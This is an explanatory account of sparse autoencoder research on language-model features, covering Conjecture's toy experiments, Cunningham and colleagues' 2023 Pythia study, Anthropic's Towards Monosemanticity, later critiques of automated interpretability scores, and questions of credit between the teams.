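The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. It also worked with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary, but these needed a stronger penalty. Conjecture treated this as a complication in the search for good settings, but much of it came from the loss formula, which divides the penalty by the dictionary size, J. A dictionary eight times larger therefore has one-eighth of the penalty on each coefficient. Sharkey later called this choice "pretty silly" in a comment on Conjecture's report. As Sharkey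 remembered it, Logan Smith, a grant-funded researcher, noticed the problem while working on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

### From artificial data to a small language model

In a real network nobody has a list of true features, so MMCS cannot show directly whether a dictionary is right. Conjecture proposed three indirect signs and checked them on the artificial data:

- **Dead entries.** Some entries stop activating altogether when the dictionary is larger than necessary or the penalty is too strong.
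- **A plateau in the loss.** At suitable settings, the error stays roughly constant as the penalty rises, then jumps.
- **Agreement between dictionaries.** Two dictionaries that have both found the true features should resemble each other, even if they differ in size.

The team then trained autoencoders on their own six-layer language model, which had 31 million parameters. The signs were quite different there. No entries died, even in a dictionary of 102,400, the loss had no clear peak to guide the choice of settings, and the similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. The dictionaries matched each other more closely than random directions would, but they often contained different features.

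If the absence of dead entries meant the dictionary was still too small, the model had more than 100,000 features. That would be over 400 for each dimension of its residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Conjecture warned that the evidence was very weak, and Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many people had read too much into it. The team also worried that the method would be extremely expensive on larger models, perhaps more expensive than training them.

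In the comments, one reader pointed out that having twice as many features as dimensions is a mild case of superposition. A rough calculation supports this. With five random features active in 256 dimensions, the false reading for an inactive feature is typically about 0.08, while an active feature averages 0.5. Another reader noticed that the procedure for correlating features gave them related probabilities but did not make one more likely when another was active. Sharkey's team agreed with the second point and accepted that stronger interference might explain much of the mismatch.

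In *Minor sparse coding update*, from early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge switched to artificial data with eight times as many features as dimensions, and to a tiny language model whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions. The plots for artificial and real activations looked much more alike than before. They suspected that they had trained the earlier autoencoders too briefly. They estimated very tentatively that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label.

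The slides give a random sample of 31 entries. Some have a clear description, such as a full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The team marked six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and others combine things with no obvious connection, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". The slides include no comparison with ordinary neurons, which Sharkey and colleagues list as a next step. They name no employer or funder for the update, and all three had left Conjecture by June 2023.

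### The public replication and Huben's explanation

Conjecture had not released its code, promising it only with the final version of its report to save work on the interim one. On 2 June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith published a replication of the toy experiment, with code on GitHub, because the original code was proprietary. Both had received LTFF grants for other projects.

Cunningham and Smith reproduced the plots of feature recovery, dead entries and agreement between dictionaries. Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné, a SERI MATS participant, supplied some of the code for generating data. A mistake in that shared code could have affected both sets of results. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had already repeated the experiment. Cunningham and Smith's main contribution was their public code, which let people outside these groups test and modify the method.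 They planned to move on to small transformers and check whether the directions were easier to interpret than neurons.

Peigné also tried to speed up training by initializing the dictionary with a sample of real data points, each of which should contain only a few features. This improved recovery early in training, but the autoencoder still took about as long to find all the features.

Robert Huben, whom Open Philanthropy supported for the later paper with Cunningham, published an explanation of Conjecture's report on 16 June. It is not clear whether that support had started by then. Huben restated the problem as a guessing game. One player secretly picks three directions in three-dimensional space, and the other has to work them out from points that each mix two of them. An autoencoder has the same task with far more directions than dimensions.

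Huben also disagreed with Conjecture about when agreement between dictionaries peaks. The Conjecture team expected the peak to come when the smaller dictionary was the right size, and thought their plot showed this. Huben thought the same plot showed the peak at half the right size. This may be because a small dictionary learns the most common features first, instead of learning mixtures of features. Its entries would then match those of a larger dictionary well even though half the features were missing. If Huben was right, researchers could not use agreement alone to tell how many features a real network has.

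Sharkey, who co-wrote the Conjecture report, roughly estimated that it had advanced Anthropic's line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months. An Anthropic researcher commented at the time that the company was already working on very similar methods. Nobody made a comparable estimate for the replication or the explanation.

### What artificial data can establish

Artificial data are good for finding faults in a method, because the right answer is known. An autoencoder that could not recover features from simple sums would have little chance with a language model. But Conjecture built its data from a few fixed directions at a time, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder is designed to find, so the method's success on these data does not show that real activations have this structure. One reader suggested training autoencoders on data without many underlying features, such as random points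 in a square, to see whether they would produce apparent features anyway. Sharkey's team was interested but had not run the test.

Neel Nanda tested part of the assumption, that features are directions, in a network that nobody had designed to satisfy it. Earlier researchers had trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations only with a non-linear method, which seemed to count against the idea. Chris Olah of Anthropic had predicted that the model might use a different set of features. Nanda, whom Elhage and colleagues describe as an external researcher, found that it tracked "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead of black and white. With those labels a linear method worked, and changing the activations along the directions it found made the model play legal moves for the altered board. The result supports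 treating features as directions in this one model, but the experiment did not test superposition.

Toy-model results also depend on choices that are easy to overlook. In 2025 Zephaniah Roe and mentor Rick Goldstein spent roughly 30 hours continuing a project from the training programme SPAR. They removed the ReLU from Anthropic's toy model and gave it 100 features in two dimensions. Anthropic's own models without a ReLU had never used superposition. Roe and Goldstein counted only the error on one target feature in each example and ignored false readings for the others. Their model gave all 100 features some direction. When they presented each feature alone, the model's strongest output was for the correct feature in 31 cases. It could identify more than 50 when trained with only one feature active at a time.

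A researcher from Apollo Research objected that this loss makes the problem unrealistically easy, because a real network has to read its features without too much interference. Roe agreed that the experiment worked only because of the changed loss, but thought real networks might have an effective way to handle interference. The toy model cannot settle this, because whether superposition requires a ReLU depends on how much false readings matter, which the experimenter decides by choosing the loss.

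## The 2023 sparse autoencoder experiments on language models

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, a mostly grant-funded team, tried sparse autoencoders on real language models. In a small model, they found directions that GPT-4 could describe more accurately than it could describe neurons or directions from older methods. The advantage was large in the early layers and had nearly disappeared by the last one. Later work weakened this evidence by showing that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can get similar scores on the same kind of test.

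Cunningham and colleagues submitted the preprint on 15 September 2023, and the paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. The preprint lists Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Smith as equal contributors, while the conference version lists Robert Huben first.

The LTFF supported Smith and Cunningham, according to Zhang and colleagues, and Open Philanthropy supported Huben. Lee Sharkey worked for Apollo Research. Ewart received a part-time LTFF grant in 2023, but the paper does not mention it. Cunningham did most of the interpretability scoring, Ewart the patching test, and Smith the case studies.

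### Smith's first features

Smith's July 2023 post, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, describes a dictionary for one 2,048-neuron MLP in Pythia-70M. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Smith trained two dictionaries and, as Conjecture had done, treated agreement between them as a sign that an entry was real.

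The post's main example is entry 52, which responds to dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. To test this interpretation, Smith put every token in the model's vocabulary in front of the phrase "for all $" and recorded how the activation changed. The tokens that lowered it most tended to be about money. When Smith subtracted the entry's contribution from the activations, the model's predictions changed only for LaTeX-related tokens. The entry also drew on between 3 and 80 neurons, depending on the threshold, so the autoencoder had done more than copy one neuron that was already easy to interpret.

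The entry also responded weakly to a phrase about a "$ 100 billion tariff", and when Smith ran single tokens on their own, most of the strongest responses had no clear link to LaTeX. Entries that appeared in only one dictionary looked more polysemantic, and most hardly ever activated. But after training further dictionaries on more data, Smith found meaningful entries that appeared in only one, so requiring dictionaries to agree was too strict a test.

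### The automatic interpretability score

Nobody could check thousands of features this way. Cunningham turned to a scoring procedure that OpenAI had published for neurons that May, and reported the first results in a forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*. The paper uses the same procedure:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the feature's activation on every token and rescale it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
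2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activation. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the activations, and ask it to explain when the feature is active.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten new fragments, five from the top 20 and five at random. Ask it to predict the activation on every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the feature's score.
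5. Skip any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the explanation is useless. The paper lists the first five features from layer 1 of the residual stream, in an arbitrary order:

| GPT-4's description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
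| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

Their average score is about 0.31, so even features that outscore the alternatives can be hard to predict. A low score can also reflect a poor explanation. In Cunningham's post, GPT-4 described one feature as the dollar sign, although the feature also responded to "£" and "€", and the score was 0.38. Cunningham thought a description covering other currencies would have scored better.

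The mixture of top and random fragments caused a more serious problem. In Cunningham's first test on the residual stream, the autoencoder's features scored no higher than the stream's individual dimensions. Some of those dimensions stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers, so an explanation like "numeric values" separates that passage from a random one without predicting anything about the tokens inside it.

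This effect can be large. Suppose the actual activations are 8, 10, 8, 10 in a top fragment and 0, 2, 0, 2 in a random one, and GPT-3.5 predicts 8, 8, 10, 10 and 0, 0, 2, 2. The correlation is zero within each fragment but 0.94 over the two together, because the predictions are high for the top fragment and low for the random one.

Cunningham then scored the top and random fragments separately, and the autoencoder's features beat every alternative on both. Splitting a measure after a disappointing result can be a way of looking for a better one, but that is less of a concern here because the autoencoder also came out ahead when the paper returned to the mixed score.

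### How the team trained the dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They ran the models on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and saved the activations from one layer at a time. They typically trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activation vectors.

The autoencoder was much like Conjecture's, except that it used one matrix, M, both to find the coefficients and to rebuild the activation:

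c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

This is known as tying the weights, and it halves the memory needed. It also builds in the assumption that the same direction both detects a feature and represents it. The team found that tied weights did not reduce performance on the residual stream, but sometimes did on MLPs.

### Comparison with neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA

For the main comparison, the team trained dictionaries with twice as many entries as dimensions, or 1,024 for Pythia-70M. They scored 150 features from each dictionary against 150 from each of four alternatives:

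- the individual dimensions of the residual stream, which play the part of neurons
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, each at right angles to the others
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent of one another as possible.

In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than all four alternatives, but their lead shrank in later layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, the strongest alternative, and in layer 5, the last layer, they showed minimal improvement.

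The team suggested that features in later layers may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them, which was all GPT-4 saw. Language models were also poor at spotting patterns that depended on the previous or next token. These explanations are plausible, but the scores also fit a simpler one, that the autoencoders worked less well in later layers.

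The paper checks two ways the comparison could be unfair. First, scores might be inflated because top fragments are easy to tell from random ones. With random fragments alone, all the scores fell, but the autoencoder still did better, especially in early layers. Second, the autoencoder's learned bias keeps a feature inactive until its input is strong enough, while a PCA direction counts as active for about half of all possible activations. The team tested this by letting only the strongest few PCA and ICA directions be active on each token, matching the autoencoder's average number of active features. This accounted for only a small part of the difference in scores.

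ICA ran so slowly that the team gave it about 4 million residual-stream activations, fewer than most autoencoders received. It might have done somewhat better with more data, although it can't find more directions than the activations have dimensions.

### Patching features in a sentence-completion task

A feature can be easy to describe without the model using it for anything. The patching test measured how much the team could change a behaviour by editing a few features. It used indirect object identification, the task from *Interpretability in the Wild*. A sentence introduces Alice and Bob, Alice gives someone a snack, and the model should predict that the recipient is Bob.

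The team made a second version of each sentence with another name, such as Vanessa, in place of Bob. They ran the model on the Vanessa sentence and saved the coefficient c̄ⱼ of each feature at one layer. Then they ran it on the Bob sentence and edited the activation x at every token:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here cⱼ is the feature's coefficient in the Bob sentence, fⱼ is its direction, and the sum covers only the features the team chose to patch. They measured success with the KL divergence, which is zero when the edited model makes exactly the same predictions as it does for the Vanessa sentence. They ran ACDC, an algorithm that Arthur Conmy had helped develop, on 50 example sentences to decide which features to patch first.

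In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, patching dictionary features reached a given KL divergence with fewer patches and smaller edits than patching PCA components. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did no better than PCA, so the advantage seems to have come from sparsity.

Sparsity also made the edit less complete. The edit changes only the part of x that the dictionary captures and leaves the rest as it was in the Bob sentence. Even with every feature patched, the model therefore doesn't fully match the Vanessa predictions, and a stronger penalty widens the gap. The dictionary is better for a small edit, but PCA is better for a complete one because its full set of components rebuilds the activation exactly. The paper tests only this task and does not include ICA or random directions in the comparison.

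### Apostrophes and closing parentheses

For the case studies, Smith looked for features that respond to a single kind of token. One feature in Pythia-70M activates almost only on apostrophes. When the team removed it from the residual stream, the model's prediction of "s" fell the most. An "s" often follows an apostrophe, as in "let's". Two other features respond to apostrophes, one in words like "I'll" and the other in words like "don't". The dimension of the residual stream that best represents apostrophes also responds to other tokens at lower activations.

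The team chose these examples by hand. To find the apostrophe feature, they ran a sentence containing "don't" and looked at the features most active on the apostrophe. They skipped the first, which mainly read an unusually large dimension of the residual stream, and the second, which responded to names like O'Brien. The examples therefore show that clean features exist, but not how common they are.

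The team also traced how features in one layer affect features in the next. They began with a feature in the last layer that makes the model predict a closing parenthesis, and collected 20 contexts in which its activation was at least half its maximum. They then removed the features in the previous layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal reduced the parenthesis feature's activation. They repeated this for the most important features, producing a tree that ran back through the model. Earlier features in the tree respond to things that often come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms.

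*sparse autoencoders future work*, a forum follow-up, gives a similar example in which a feature for acronyms after an opening parenthesis depends on one feature for acronyms and another for the parenthesis. In other cases, the earlier feature is the same feature one layer back. Since each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, part of such a tree of dependencies may show the model carrying information forward rather than computing anything new.

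### What the dictionaries missed

Cunningham and colleagues also replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers on it. The model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The typical probability it gave the correct next token therefore fell from 4% to 2.5%, which shows that the reconstruction had lost a good deal of the information the model uses to predict tokens.

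The loss function may partly explain this, since it rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the details affect the model's output. The team proposed training to minimize the change in that output instead. In preliminary runs on a different model, GPT-2 small, adding this term to the objective reduced the increase in perplexity to 2.6.

Sparse autoencoders worked less well on MLPs than on the residual stream. Many MLP features scored better than neurons, but many others never activated, particularly in the middle and later layers. In one dictionary with twice as many entries as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to score, which left fewer usable features than neurons. Removing the L1 penalty did not solve the problem. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more features active, and the team planned to restart dead features during training.

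The team tried to connect features through the model's weights by passing a layer 4 feature through the next MLP and comparing the result with the layer 5 dictionary, but they found no meaningful matches. They suspected that a single feature on its own was unlike anything the MLP normally receives.

### Scores from random networks

The 2023 comparison tested several ways of dividing up one trained model, but not whether the score depends on the model having learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. An AI judge read a description of each feature and picked out the examples that correctly marked where the feature was active.

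In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores. A random network can't have learned about grammar or court cases, so the scores must partly reflect something simpler. In a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the scores depend partly on each token having a consistent vector. In the random networks without this noise, the word "small" always enters as the same vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it even though the network has learned nothing.

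A short calculation shows why random weights need not destroy such features. If an input is a sparse mixture of feature directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries of z are active, and only their directions have changed. Real transformers also have non-linear steps, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may strengthen it.

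It is unclear how far the criticism applies to the model that produced the 2023 scores. Heap and colleagues write that random versions of smaller models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and that the gap between random and trained versions narrowed for larger models. But in their appendix, they describe the detailed results for Pythia-70M as similar across trained and random versions. They also used larger dictionaries and a different kind of autoencoder than the 2023 experiments did.

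In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Several features in the 2023 paper are also this simple, including those for full stops, newlines and the word "the". Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not enough evidence that autoencoders learn something from trained models, but they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

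Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In their most successful baseline, each dictionary entry started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also did about as well as ordinary ones at changing one fact about a city without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

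This baseline is less random than it sounds, because its entries can still learn a lot. For example, an entry made of 0.8 parts its starting direction and 0.6 parts a feature at right angles to it has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. When the directions were completely fixed, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues use their results to criticize the tests and explicitly do not offer them as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

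Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability scores are not comparable with those from 2023. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), in current versions of the test a judge predicts whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage, and the score is the share of correct answers. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so guessing would score about 0.5, compared with about zero on the correlation used in 2023.

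Better measures of interpretability may be possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses images to compare trained autoencoders with untrained ones and with random activations. Three of the measures it tests clearly distinguished the trained autoencoders from the other two, while an older monosemanticity score hardly did.

### What features do, according to the weights

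In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each feature's direction with the model's own weights because, they argue, describing a feature only by the text that activates it leaves out what happens when the model uses it. They use one calculation to find which output tokens the feature makes more likely, and another to find how it affects the next layer's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

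In two of Google's Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as different spellings of "trust". That share depends on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose for their three measures. They set each cutoff at the measure's median in one chosen layer, so the share of that layer's features passing all three would be an eighth if the measures were unrelated and half if they were identical. The depth patterns are more reliable because they changed little when Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs.

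Other features direct attention. Some make a token attend to a few specific kinds of information elsewhere in the text, and others make later tokens attend to it. Liu and Deng tested this by removing features one at a time. Removing a feature changed the relevant attention more than removing a matched feature did in at least 93% of pairs for the first group and at least 88% for the second. A description based on text alone could miss these roles.

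The results give some support to the 2023 team's explanation for low scores in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features tied to particular output tokens rises from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last. If Pythia is similar, many of its late features would be easier to understand from their outputs, as the closing-parenthesis feature was. Nobody has rescored the 2023 dictionaries to check this.

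The 2023 team tried to use the weights to follow features through an MLP, but failed because the MLP's non-linear step makes the effect of one feature depend on which others are active. Liu and Deng avoid this problem, without solving it, by comparing features with token vectors and with the inputs to attention, where the calculations are linear apart from a normalisation step.

### Which of the 2023 claims survive

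The claim that autoencoder features are easier to describe than neurons or PCA directions still holds for the early layers of Pythia-70M, and none of these later studies repeated that comparison. The reason for the advantage is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions can pick out concepts well if the autoencoder learns when to activate them, so the 2023 features may have scored well partly because the autoencoder learned when to activate them, rather than because it found good directions. Cunningham had found that adding a simple threshold to random directions barely helped, but a threshold is much less flexible than a trained encoder. The 2023 autoencoders used the same matrix to set the directions and to determine when they activate, so the paper's results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

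The causal evidence from individual features has held up better. A random network makes no sensible predictions, so it could not produce an apostrophe feature whose removal specifically lowers the prediction of "s". Liu and Deng found comparable effects in much larger models. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature tied to particular tokens changed the prediction of its main token more than removing a matched feature did. The patching result is weaker, since it shows an advantage over PCA on one task and, after the work of Korznikov and colleagues, also needs a comparison with a dictionary of random directions.

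Cunningham and colleagues went too far in concluding that their method could resolve superposition in language models. Resolving superposition would mean recovering the model's own features, which should outnumber its dimensions. But dictionaries with fewer entries than dimensions had similar interpretability scores, so the scores are not evidence of extra features. The team also found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no dictionary size or penalty that was clearly right. They took this as some evidence against a single correct way to divide up the activations.

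Tests on artificial data, where the features are known, give further reason for doubt because they show that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the features behind them. Conjecture's data had two features for every dimension, and its autoencoder found nearly all of them. But Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features for every dimension and made some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%.

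The team correctly predicted that the method would scale. Companies later trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which are far larger than any model an independent researcher could have studied in 2023.

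## A comparison with Anthropic's parallel result

On 4 October 2023, 19 days after Cunningham and colleagues submitted their preprint, Anthropic published its own study of sparse autoencoders, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023). Anthropic's team used far more data and checked their features more thoroughly, but they studied a language model with only one layer. The two papers allow a rough comparison between a mostly grant-funded team of five authors and a company team of 24. Anthropic had better evidence that features are interpretable, and it would almost certainly have published without the smaller team's work. The smaller team showed that the method could work in models with several layers.

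### What Anthropic did

Anthropic first tried to train models without superposition, as Jermyn had done with toy models. It gave up partly because of a simple counterexample. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each has its own correct next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though this model has no superposition. Jermyn had earlier found that monosemantic and polysemantic networks could reach the same loss. Bricken and colleagues, who included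 Jermyn, by then an Anthropic employee, report that this seems to have been a peculiarity of the toy task.

They turned instead to analyzing a model they had already trained. Its single MLP layer had 512 neurons, and they trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from it. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, but most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. The autoencoder was much like Conjecture's, but it had an extra learned bias, which it subtracted from each activation before encoding and added back after decoding. Four times during training, the team looked for entries that had stopped activating and redirected them toward inputs the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. Such dead entries had been a serious problem for Cunningham and colleagues in MLP layers.

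Jermyn rated a random sample of 162 features and neurons blind, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The sample was divided into 412 intervals from weak to strong activation, because many polysemantic neurons look clean if a rater sees only the strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, also predicted activations from written descriptions better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude judged from the description whether a feature or neuron would make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is useful because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on their effect on the model's output.

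The team studied a few features in much more detail. One of them responds mostly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model write Arabic. The team found a very similar feature in a second transformer trained from a different random start, and the activations of the two features had a correlation of 0.91. Across all features in the dictionary, the median correlation with the best match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

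These checks had weaknesses too. The only human rater was an author, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the detailed examples because they were easy to analyse. They also excluded 460 of the 4,096 entries because these were never or almost never active. As a control, they trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. This autoencoder found many features for single tokens, and others that they could not interpret. Cunningham and colleagues had no such control, and later work by Heap and colleagues showed why one was needed. But Anthropic's team judged the shuffled model by eye and reported no scores for it.

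### The two studies side by side

Three days after Anthropic's paper came out, Robert Huben posted *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* on LessWrong. Huben wrote it without feedback from Anthropic and had to estimate the size of the company's model. The table combines Huben's comparison with details from the two papers.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
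| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | One layer, trained for the study |
| Parameters, excluding embeddings | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 (Huben's estimate) |
| Location | Mainly the residual stream | MLP activations |
| Training data for the autoencoder | 5 to 50 million vectors | 8 billion vectors |
| Entries per dimension | Mostly 2 | 1 to 256, mainly 8 |
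| Encoder and decoder | Same matrix | Separate matrices |
| Dead entries | Left alone | Reset during training |
| Human checks | Hand-picked case studies | Case studies and blind ratings by one author |
| Automated checks | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude |
| Compared with | Single dimensions, random directions, PCA, ICA | Neurons, a model with shuffled weights |
| Causal tests | Removing features, patching on one task, tracing features across layers | Removing features, holding them at a high value |

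Anthropic used between 160 and 1,600 times as much data but studied a much smaller language model. Huben estimates that the Pythia models had about 95 and 1,500 times as many parameters as Anthropic's, excluding those that only convert tokens to and from vectors.

The papers also measure what their dictionaries miss in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream with their reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rose from 3.22 to 3.69. If deleting the residual stream would leave Pythia guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens, for a loss of 10.82, the reconstruction would keep (10.82 − 3.69)/(10.82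 − 3.22), or about 94%, on Anthropic's scale. The higher figure doesn't show that the smaller team's dictionary is better, because the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far. Deleting it does far more damage than deleting one MLP, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

### Who gets the credit

Huben wrote that both teams had followed Conjecture's December 2022 report, but did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. In a comment under the report, Tristan Hume of Anthropic wrote that the company was already using sparse autoencoders when it came out, but had not tried Conjecture's three ways of finding the right dictionary size. Contact went both ways, since Conjecture thanked Trenton Bricken for comments on the report.

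Conjecture probably influenced Anthropic's choice of method. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the interpretability team wrote that it was concentrating on dictionary learning, the general problem of finding such a list of directions. Its concerns about the standard algorithms were reasons to prefer Conjecture's kind of autoencoder, although it found autoencoders harder to train. By October it had chosen autoencoders because they could handle very large datasets and because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the language model itself could not read. Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit" for focusing on autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

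Anthropic's researchers also credit the grant-funded team, describing its work as a "parallel investigation" with "very similar themes" and discussing its forum posts one by one. Some of Anthropic's features resemble ones Smith had reported, such as detectors for German text and for title case. Anthropic's researchers thank Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Ewart for comments on their paper, and Cunningham and colleagues thank Jermyn for comments on theirs.

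The two teams shared a source and read each other's drafts, so they were not as separate as one reader of Huben's post suggested. The reader called the papers a case of multiple discovery, in which separate groups reach the same result at about the same time, and concluded that no single team was critical. Huben's own description, "a form of replication", is fair within limits. The teams used different models and looked at different parts of them, so neither result is likely to be an accident of one setup. But both used the same sparsity penalty and relied partly on descriptions written by a language model, so a flaw in either method could have misled both teams.

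Outside these groups, credit was shared less evenly. One reviewer of Conjecture's report seems to have thought it reproduced Anthropic's results, and apologised for confusing the order when a reply pointed out the dates. Astral Codex Ten's popular explainer, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, introduced Anthropic's paper by saying that someone had finally claimed to have looked inside an AI. Researchers were more careful. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites Conjecture's report and both 2023 papers together when introducing the method.

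### Which paper mattered more

A draft of the LTFF's payout report set off a disagreement about the value of the two papers. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, ranked the work on sparse autoencoders, by both independent researchers and Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety read the draft and strongly objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on and the independent work did not. Zhang found the argument "plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing". Neither person's authority is easy to assess. Zhang's fund had paid for some of the independent work, and Zhang admits to lacking the expertise to judge it. Zhang does not name the critic, but confirmed that the person does not work at Anthropic.

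The critic was right about the main question of whether the features are interpretable. Anthropic's ratings covered the whole range of activations, while Cunningham and colleagues relied mainly on the mixed score, which has a known weakness. Bricken and colleagues also built large dictionaries for an MLP layer, which the smaller team admitted it could not do reliably.

But the critic went too far in dismissing the independent evidence. Bricken and colleagues say that their results might not carry over to larger models, because features in a one-layer model affect the output almost linearly. They take some reassurance from the interpretable features others had found in models with several layers, and they cite Cunningham and colleagues as a reason to hope that the method would scale. Of the two teams, only Cunningham's compared autoencoders with PCA and ICA. Its paper would have been more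 useful to a researcher deciding whether to try an autoencoder on an ordinary language model or use an older, simpler technique.

### What an outsider needed to repeat the work

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda repeated Anthropic's experiment on a freely available one-layer model and reproduced the main results. Excluding a large group of features that almost never activated, six of the first eight he looked at seemed interpretable. Replacing the MLP with the reconstruction kept 92% of its contribution to the loss.

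Training took about 12 hours on a single A6000 graphics card and used 2 billion activation vectors. That is at least 40 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used, so money was probably not the only reason they used so little data. Larger language models take more computing power to run, but a weekend on one card would still have allowed much more training. The team may not have known how much difference more data would make. Bricken and colleagues had found that features became "sharper" with more data.

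Nanda also needed practical knowledge. The first few autoencoders failed because the sparsity penalty was too high. Anthropic's authors advised against putting tokens from the same passage into one training batch, and Nanda, who had no room to store 2 billion activations, kept a constantly refilled pool instead. Even so, about 60% of the dictionary entries almost never activated, compared with 11% dead or nearly dead in Anthropic's main dictionary. This may be because Nanda used a simpler method of resetting them. Nanda released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and some rough code so that others would not have to solve these problems again.

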